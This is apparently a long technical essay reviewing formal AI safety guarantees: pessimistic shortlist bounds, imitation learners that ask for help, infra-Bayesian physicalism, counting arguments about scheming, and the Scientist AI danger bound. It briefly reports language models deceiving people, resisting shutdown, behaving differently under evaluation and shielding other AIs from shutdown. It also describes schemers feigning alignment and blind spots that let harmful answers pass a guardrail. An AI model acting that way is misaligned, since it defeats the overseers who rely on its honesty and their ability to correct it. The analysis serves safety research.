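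$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm})\;\le\;\max_{\text{shortlist}}P(\text{harm})$$

at every moment and for every action under consideration.

The proof uses $W$, which is 1 divided by the true theory's current posterior probability. When the true theory generates the data, $W$ doesn't rise on average. The paper compares it to a share price. If the chance of the price ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value were greater than $\delta$, we could buy the share, sell it at that price and expect a profit, which is impossible if the price doesn't rise on average. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta w$. Since $\delta w$ is more than $\alpha$, and the posteriors of any group of theories add up to at most 1, the true theory then always stays on the shortlist, and the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

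A hidden-agent theory can therefore raise a false alarm but can't conceal a danger, however long its agent waits. The result also helps when a record of harm might differ from the harm itself. While the record is accurate, the theory about the record and the theory about the harm both stay on the shortlist, so if the true theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the system can block the first attempt.

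The smaller the true theory's prior $w$ is, the smaller $\alpha$ has to be. If $w$ is $2^{-20}$ and we accept a 1% chance of failure, $\alpha$ has to be below about one in 100 million. As many as 100 million theories could then be on the shortlist, and any of them could block an action. If a rival is 140 bits shorter than the true theory, $w$ is at most $2^{-140}$ and $\alpha$ has to be below $10^{-44}$. So the method can tolerate a prior that favours hidden agents, but only if a vast number of other theories can also block actions.

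The paper tests the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which of them increase the reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally probable at the start. The machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Each episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the results cover 10,000 episodes.

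When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the safety check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When it was close to 1, the check rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. Values in between gave results similar to ordinary averaging, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. Since the true list has a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 1/20,000, where the check is overcautious.

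Some of the explosions came from the risk limit itself. Even a check that used the true list allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one.

An even more basic requirement is that $w$ isn't zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that nobody can check this without first establishing that the system's theories describe the world adequately, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The paper on the harm bound partly answers this for independent observations from a fixed source. In that case, if the true theory is missing, the posterior settles on the theories whose predictions are closest to the true theory's. But a theory that predicts the data well can still be badly wrong about harm.

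Developers also have to estimate $w$, which depends on the reference language. If they believe $w$ is $2^{-20}$ when it is really $2^{-50}$, they could set $\alpha$ about a billion times too high.

False alarms are also an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are dangerous. As in the vaccine example, caution based on a hidden-agent theory could keep preventing the trial that would refute the theory. The paper suggests having a human mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

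### Asking for help when theories disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses the same kind of shortlist in a system that imitates a person. The system's theories are models of how the person chooses actions. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks the person to choose.

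Suppose one model gives a driver a 70% chance of braking and a 30% chance of swerving, while another gives 40% and 60%. The imitator brakes with probability 40%, swerves with probability 30%, and asks for help with the remaining 30%.

This works well against a model that gives normal outputs for years and then outputs a harmful action. If the true model assigns that action zero probability, the imitator won't take it without first asking the person. The person then chooses something else, which is evidence against the harmful model.

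Let $w$ now be the prior probability of the true model of the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, and they recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$. They also limit how often the imitator asks. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

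$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so questions become rarer over time, but the theorem's bound on it can be enormous. With two actions, $w=2^{-20}$ and $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the bound is about $6\times10^{34}$. An imitator that took a billion steps a second could ask at every step for longer than the universe has existed and still be within the bound.

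In practice the imitator may need to ask far fewer questions. In a toy example, it takes over from a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, about one for every 25 restaurant requests, and no client ever left.

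But none of those models contained an agent waiting to misbehave. The paper suggests reducing the number of later questions by first letting the imitator watch the person for a while, so that the true model gains probability. This works if many of the wrong models soon make predictions that differ from the true model's. It hardly works against hidden agents that wait for different days, because one model is then wrong only at the first step, another only at the second, and so on, and each observation rules out just one of them.

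Another theorem shows that an event, such as a disaster, is unlikely with the imitator in charge if it would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, provided that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. But the upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator falls very slowly as its probability under the person falls. With the figures above, the theorem gives no useful limit unless the probability under the person is below $10^{-10^{11}}$.

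These guarantees assume that the true model of the person is among the candidates, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating its weight. The guarantees also require a trustworthy person who is available to answer. Even a perfect imitator would only do what that person would have done, which limits its use for questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Removing the cost of locating the observer

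In the malign prior argument, the plain theory loses weight because it has to specify where in the universe its data come from. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism partly to remove this disadvantage. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes it as a mathematical form of the view that something exists if the universe runs a particular computation. A conventional theory needs a bridge rule to connect the universe to the predictor's camera, but a physicalist theory describes only the universe. The same procedure is then used for every theory to work out which computations its universe runs. An agent that knows its own program can find itself by checking whether the universe runs that program, and with what inputs.

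Roughly, a universe runs a computation if something physical depends on the result. When someone enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the display depends on the answer. If nobody ever worked out 7 × 9 and nothing was ever arranged in seven rows of nine, the universe would not be running that computation, because the world would look the same whatever the answer was.

With the invented figures for Christiano's argument, leaving out the bits that specify a location in each theory shortens the plain theory from 650 bits to 400 and the rival from 510 to 450. The plain theory goes from $2^{140}$ times less probable than the rival to $2^{50}$ times more probable. This is only a rough guide, because physicalism also changes how the rival would work. Its inhabitants would have to run the agent's program themselves instead of writing data into a channel.

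The approach also addresses theories whose triggers are simple only from the observer's point of view. In a conventional theory, "when every pixel is the same colour, the laws of physics change" is a short addition, because the pixels are what the theory predicts. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that a physicalist theory would have to describe those pixels in terms of fundamental physics, which takes far more bits. A hidden agent that waits for such a signal would become much less probable.

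The "infra-Bayesian" part replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and judges each action by its worst expected result across the set. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a response to cases where the true environment may not be among the hypotheses. Physicalism also needs this kind of uncertainty because an agent has to treat more than one result of a computation as possible to ask whether the world depends on that result.

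In the original version, an agent could never prefer that fewer computations run, so it had to treat the destruction of the universe as the worst possible outcome. Kosoy considered this the strongest objection to the theory. The 2025 post removes this restriction by changing the procedure that identifies computations.

The theory is defined only for finite sets of possible universes, and Kosoy and Appel presented it without a proof that physicalist agents learn faster than conventional ones. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

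Physicalism would also be awkward to combine with Scientist AI. A physicalist agent finds its place in the world by looking for its own program, whereas the 2025 Scientist AI paper recommends leaving the AI out of the questions it answers, to reduce the chance that it becomes aware of its situation. Physicalism does little about hidden agents in our own world, because the theories with and without the neighbour describe the same universe with the same laws, and adding the neighbour still takes about 50 bits.

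## Whether the argument carries over to trained neural networks

A prior over theories affects a trained network only through the answers that training aims for. If the posterior gives hidden agents very little weight, a network that reproduces it exactly will do the same. But real networks only approximate the posterior, and a theory's length doesn't determine their errors. A weather network could skew its forecasts towards outcomes it prefers even if every theory with a hidden agent has little weight.

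For neural networks, the question is how likely training is to produce one with its own goals. Researchers have tried to answer it by counting the possible networks with and without such goals and by comparing how simple the two kinds are.

### The Go calculation

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, calls a system agentic if it reliably achieves its goals despite chance and opposition. In the talk's Go example, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$, or about $2^{-664}$.

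Bengio treats the 664 bits both as the length of a description of winning play and as a score for agency. A predictor that skews its answers to gain power would need a high score, so such predictors make up an exponentially small fraction of all predictors. Bengio concludes that training is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

But rarity among random behaviours is different from description length. Suppose a program that contains the rules of Go and searches every continuation takes 10,000 bits. Random play wins a thousand games in a row with probability $2^{-664{,}000}$, while the program wins them all without getting any longer. If we choose programs by coin flips instead of choosing moves at random, the chance of winning all thousand games is at least $2^{-10{,}000}$. The search program becomes the likelier source of an unbroken winning record after only 16 games. (It would take far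 too long to run, so a real player also needs a good sense of which moves to consider, and that takes many more bits.)

A randomly initialised network doesn't exactly match either case. Its weights are random, but each weight affects many answers, so the answers aren't independent. The Go calculation therefore doesn't give the share of networks that are agentic.

Even a correct share wouldn't determine what training produces. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that so few of the possible proteins work that nothing could find a working one at random. But neither natural selection nor training searches at random. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare. Random answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions are all correct with probability $2^{-1000}$, yet training finds accurate networks because it repeatedly adjusts them to reduce their errors.

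Bengio's argument therefore also requires that training not push networks towards agency. The talk sets two conditions for this. The system must not interact with the world during training in a way that lets its outputs affect its later errors, and training must not reward it for anticipating such effects.

### Earlier counts of scheming networks

An older argument uses counting to reach the opposite conclusion. It concerns schemers, AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith discussed the argument that a schemer can have almost any goal, whereas a non-schemer must have one from a much narrower range. On this argument, if training picks a goal more or less at random from those that lead to good performance, it will probably pick a schemer's.

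The two counts differ because one covers all possible behaviours, among which successful long-term plotting is very rare, while the other covers only capable planners that perform well in training. Plotters might be common among those planners, because many different goals would give a planner a reason to perform well. *Counting arguments in AI safety* points out that any counting argument relies on the assumption that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

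In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) objected that the same reasoning would predict that networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns the right answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and then faces 10,000 new ones. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ ways to answer the new questions, all consistent with the training answers, and nearly all of them get about half wrong. Trained networks often do far better than that, so giving every behaviour equal weight must be a mistake. Belrose and Pope also doubted that networks have inner goals separate from their behaviour.

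Critics of the essay replied that networks generalise partly because researchers spent years finding methods that make them do so, and that nobody had comparable methods for preventing scheming. Some still agreed that counting with equal weights was a very weak argument.

Simplicity arguments replace equal weights with a preference for short descriptions. That preference explains why networks generalise, but it makes the conclusion depend on how many bits it takes to specify different goals. Hubinger left the size of that difference open, and Carlsmith doubted that anyone should rely heavily on the idea of a short pointer to a goal.

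Bengio and colleagues cite later experiments in which language models deceived people, resisted shutdown or behaved differently when they recognised an evaluation. These results show that trained networks can behave this way, but not that short descriptions are the reason. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio traced much of the problem to the training data and the rewards. He mentioned models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He found this hard to explain as a way of earning rewards, but people often protect others like themselves, and the models had learned to imitate people.

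Scientist AI would be trained differently, so these experiments don't directly test it. Bengio and colleagues replaced the Go calculation with a theorem for the new design.

### The 2026 bound

Bengio and colleagues define a network's danger by the effects its answers would have, regardless of its internal workings. The designers specify a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that the network itself predicts would raise the log-odds of $H$ by too much compared with giving no answer. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A network is dangerous if, according to the Bayesian posterior, using it with this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$.

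For example, suppose the posterior probability of $H$ is 1% if the system never answers and 2% if people use the guarded network. The log-odds rise by $\ln(99/49)$, or about 0.7, so the network is dangerous if $A_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.5.

This definition covers networks that have a secret plan, have an unlucky set of blind spots, or give a hidden-agent theory more weight than the posterior does. It doesn't cover a posterior that itself gives such a theory too much weight.

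Next, Bengio and colleagues sort networks by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior's. A loss band contains all the networks whose losses fall in the same narrow range. The bound uses two numbers:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any loss band, when networks get their weights from random initialisation alone.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

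Theorem 5.26 states that at every step $t$ of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the network is dangerous at step } t)\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

After $t$ steps, the network is in some loss band. By the definition of $R_{\text{shell}}$, at most a share $R_{\text{shell}}$ of that band was dangerous under random initialisation, and training has multiplied this share by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. The dangerous share of every band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is the average over the bands the network might be in.

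Suppose one in a billion randomly initialised networks is dangerous in the high-loss band, one in 100 million in the middle band and one in ten million in the low-loss band. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is then one in ten million. If training multiplies each band's share by at most 50, the chance of a dangerous network is at most five in a million. If training could multiply it by ten million, the bound would be uninformative, because it would be 1 and no probability exceeds 1.

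Training can move networks from high-loss bands to low-loss ones without affecting the bound, since the theorem compares only networks with similar losses. This makes the theorem more relevant to real training than the Go calculation, but also makes $R_{\text{shell}}$ harder to estimate.

The theorem needs dangerous networks to be rare even among the tiny fraction of randomly initialised networks that happen to start with low losses. Those networks are capable, whereas nearly all random networks have high losses and are useless. Suppose one random network in $10^{200}$ has a low loss, and half of those are dangerous. Dangerous low-loss networks then make up only one in $2\times10^{200}$ of all random networks, but $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least one half. The paper calls rarity at each fixed loss "the stronger claim we need". In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio made the requirement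 sound easier to meet when he described the result as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network couldn't do unless you were "incredibly unlucky".

Dangerous networks are probably less common at very low losses. A network may need to learn how manipulation works to predict what manipulators do, but if it uses what it learned to conceal harm, it gives wrong answers, which increase the loss. At zero loss, the network gives the same answers as the posterior, so it is safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues offer this zero-loss argument as a fallback for readers who doubt their assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$, though it applies only in the limit of unlimited computing power.

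### Many small errors or one large blind spot

Why should dangerous networks be rare among those with similar losses? The paper's example is a mental-health chatbot whose replies have to pass a Scientist AI guardrail. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one network in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of networks that make all 10,000 is

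$$\left(10^{-2}\right)^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

Bengio and colleagues give this number only to convey the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number's size depends entirely on that assumption. If one network in a thousand has a general blind spot for slow manipulation, it might make all 10,000 mistakes for that reason, and about one network in a thousand would be dangerous. Networks generalise by using the same weights for similar questions, so their errors on those questions are likely to be correlated.

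Such a blind spot might also barely affect the loss. The design requires training to give some minimum weight to questions about harm. Suppose these questions get 1% of the total weight, spread evenly over a billion of them. The 10,000 critical ones then have a ten-millionth of the total. If the network puts the chance of harm at 0.1% on each critical question where the posterior puts it at 50%, its log loss on each rises by about 4 bits. The average loss over all questions rises by only 0.0000004 bits, which would be very hard to detect among the network's ordinary errors.

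Giving the critical questions more weight would help, but the designers would have to know which questions they were.

### Training that ignores consequences

The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ rests mainly on consequence-invariant training. In such training, nothing rewards, penalises or selects a network because of what its answers would cause. Developers can't choose between saved versions of a network by checking which predicted better after release, because a network could do well on that test by making the world easier to predict.

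LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict how the team will do. The player could predict a loss and then make the prediction come true by playing badly on purpose. The network can't improve its score by changing the world, because its training data are fixed before training starts, though it can still forecast what its answers would cause.

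The formal definition uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle $\sigma$ exchanges possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. Let $\sigma Q$ be the network $Q$ with the futures exchanged in its questions. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle and any two networks $Q$ and $R$, a single training step is as likely to turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma R$ as to turn $Q$ into $R$:

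$$\Pr(Q\to R)=\Pr(\sigma Q\to\sigma R).$$

Training must therefore treat the original and shuffled versions alike.

One of the paper's examples is a number that starts at zero, goes up or down by one at each step, and is influenced by the published forecast. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for "up" is self-fulfilling, so a predictor could steer the number while staying accurate. To steer it towards 5, the predictor would forecast 75% for "up" when the number is below 5 and 25% when it is above. A predictor that is itself consequence-invariant can't do this, because it has to behave the same way when "up" and "down" are exchanged, and the exchange would turn its target into −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, which the exchange doesn't change.

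A trained network may not have this symmetry. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has it, but they require it only of the training process rather than of the trained network, because a randomly initialised network almost certainly won't have it. The protection also depends on how many equally probable alternatives to a harmful outcome the system's questions can express, and the paper doesn't analyse that number.

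LawZero's conclusion that Scientist AI's training "does not produce a schemer" goes further than the theorem, because training that never rewards a goal could still produce one by accident. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is meant to limit such accidents. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result more cautiously, as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

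Training on fixed data also has a drawback. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the earlier plan, argues that a system can't identify the correct causal theory from data unless it acts on the world or makes causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions, such as that causes come before effects, are easy to find. Scientist AI can also learn from records of other people's experiments. But when several causal theories fit the data equally well, their relative probabilities depend on their priors, so the choice of prior matters more for a system that can't run its own experiments.

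According to the same critique, a system with no goals might answer a question about curing cancer with a plan that involves building an agent. The theorem defines danger by the effects of answers, not by the network's goals, so its definition covers such an answer if the posterior predicts the harm.

### Four terms in an exponent

Theorem B.10, in an appendix to the paper, gives a more detailed bound for a single loss band $B$:

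$$\Pr(\text{dangerous at step } t\mid B)\;\le\;\exp\!\big[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\ln N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\big].$$

The first three terms raise the bound and the last one lowers it. In the table, $m_H$ is the number of independent errors that the harm requires.

| Term | What it measures | What Bengio and colleagues say about its size |
|---|---|---|
| $K_B(t)$ | How well features that training can respond to pick out dangerous networks | They expect it to be of the order of $m_H$ |
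| $K_B^{\mu}$ | How much more often random initialisation produces dangerous networks than a neutral count would | It is zero in the ideal case |
| $\ln N_H(B)$ | How many different patterns of error would cause the harm | They expect it to be of the order of $m_H$ |
| $d_B\Psi_B$ | How rare each of these patterns is within the band | They assume it is large, and derive it only for a special case |

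In the special case, errors are equally likely to point in any direction in a space with $d_B$ dimensions, roughly one for each possible question. The $m_H$ harm-related dimensions then contain a share $m_H/d_B$ of a network's total squared error on average. If a dangerous network needs a larger share $v$, the chance of reaching it is at most

$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{d_B}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m_H/d_B}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m_H/d_B}\right)\right].$$

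With a million questions and 10,000 critical errors, the average share is 1%. Suppose $K_B(t)$ and $\ln N_H(B)$ are 10,000 each and $K_B^{\mu}$ is zero. If danger requires a 10% share, the last term of the theorem is about 72,000, so the exponent is about −52,000 and the chance of danger is below $10^{-22{,}000}$. If danger requires only a 2% share, the last term is about 2,000, which is smaller than the other terms combined, so the bound is useless.

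The required share depends on the loss band. If the loss averages squared errors over all questions equally, a 10% share means the critical squared errors must be ten times the band's average, and a 2% share means twice the average. Adding more questions then makes little difference. With ten million questions and critical errors still ten times the average, the last term is about 70,000, slightly less than before. So the protection here arises mainly because harm requires errors much larger than the network's usual ones, not because there are so many questions.

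That favours well-trained networks, whose usual errors are small. Early in training, a network's usual errors may be as large as the critical ones, so this calculation gives little assurance of safety. At that stage, the argument has to rely on the network being too incompetent to cause the harm.

Initialisation might not help as much as the paper suggests either. Bengio and colleagues note that a network whose initial answers are all close to 50% won't start out classifying dangerous things as safe. But the guardrail compares the chance of harm with and without an answer. A network that gives 50% in both cases predicts no increase, so with any threshold above zero the guardrail releases the answer, and people are protected at that stage because the answers are useless.

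### What the proofs leave to argument

Bengio and colleagues use the labels "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from their definitions and requirements, and "claim" and "assumption" for less formal parts of the case. Both bounds are theorems. They argue, but do not prove, that $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small, and they say that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

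The argument also relies on consequence-invariant training, but the algebra in the proofs doesn't use it. The proof of Theorem 5.26 needs only the limit $C_{\text{bad}}$, wherever it comes from. Theorem B.10 lists consequence-invariance as a condition, but its proof works by multiplying a limit on the initial share by a limit on how much training can increase it. Consequence-invariance gives a reason to expect that increase to be small.

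The length of theories doesn't appear in either bound. It affects the posterior that the network is trained to approximate, and therefore what counts as "dangerous", but no step shows that agentic networks are rare because an agent adds bits to a theory.

The appendix describes two ways in which the more detailed bound could fail.

The last term could become much smaller if harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which a network can change greatly with little effect on its loss. The blind spot that added 0.0000004 bits to the loss is an example. Networks in the same band can differ widely in such directions, so large harmful errors may be common among them. In the example with a million questions, suppose this raises the average share of harm-related error from 1% to 1.9%, while danger requires 2%. If the same formula still applied, the upper limit on the chance of reaching 2% would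 rise from about $10^{-850}$ to about two in a million, before counting the other terms.

The other possible failure is that dangerous networks differ from the rest in some feature that can affect training, such as the gradients (the directions in which training would change the weights), the remaining errors on training questions, or the curvature of the loss. Suppose one in a million networks in a band is dangerous, but one in a thousand of the band's networks with unusually low curvature is dangerous. Then $K_B(t)$ is at least $\ln 1000$, or about 7. If training also favours low curvature, it could make dangerous networks up to a thousand times more common without rewarding harm.

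The definition allows $K_B(t)$ to be large. A feature that identified dangerous networks perfectly could multiply their share by a larger factor the rarer they were, and in the extreme case it would cancel their rarity completely. Measuring more features makes it more plausible that they capture everything training responds to, but also more likely that together they identify the dangerous networks.

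A large $K_B(t)$ needn't be a bad sign, though. Errors on training questions about harm could easily reveal a dangerous network, and training would use those errors to correct it. Bengio and colleagues therefore focus on whether training makes dangerous networks more common on average, not on whether some feature could identify them in the worst case.

### How to test it

The paper proposes training many networks from independent random starting points, grouping them into narrow bands of loss, and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. If researchers found none among 1,000 networks, they could be 95% confident only that the share of dangerous networks was below about 0.3%, provided their search would have recognised one.

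Random initialisation also almost never produces a low-loss network, so researchers can't measure $R_{\text{shell}}$ at low losses just by initialising many networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that sample rare states. They also propose checking whether gradients, curvature or remaining errors predict danger among networks with similar losses, which would test whether $K_B(t)$ is large.

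All these tests need a way to recognise danger, but the definition of danger relies on a posterior that nobody can compute for the real world. In a toy world with a few dozen possible theories about a rain gauge, researchers could calculate the exact posterior, train thousands of small networks to approximate it, and count how many hide the neighbour's tampering. They could then see whether errors about tampering occur independently or together, though larger networks might behave differently.

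Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's plans include training models with fewer than about ten billion weights from scratch and fine-tuning existing models, to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. Fine-tuning is cheaper but gives up the theorem's guarantee. That guarantee depends on the share of dangerous networks in the distribution from which training starts, and an existing language model may already have learned goals from imitating people and seeking their approval.
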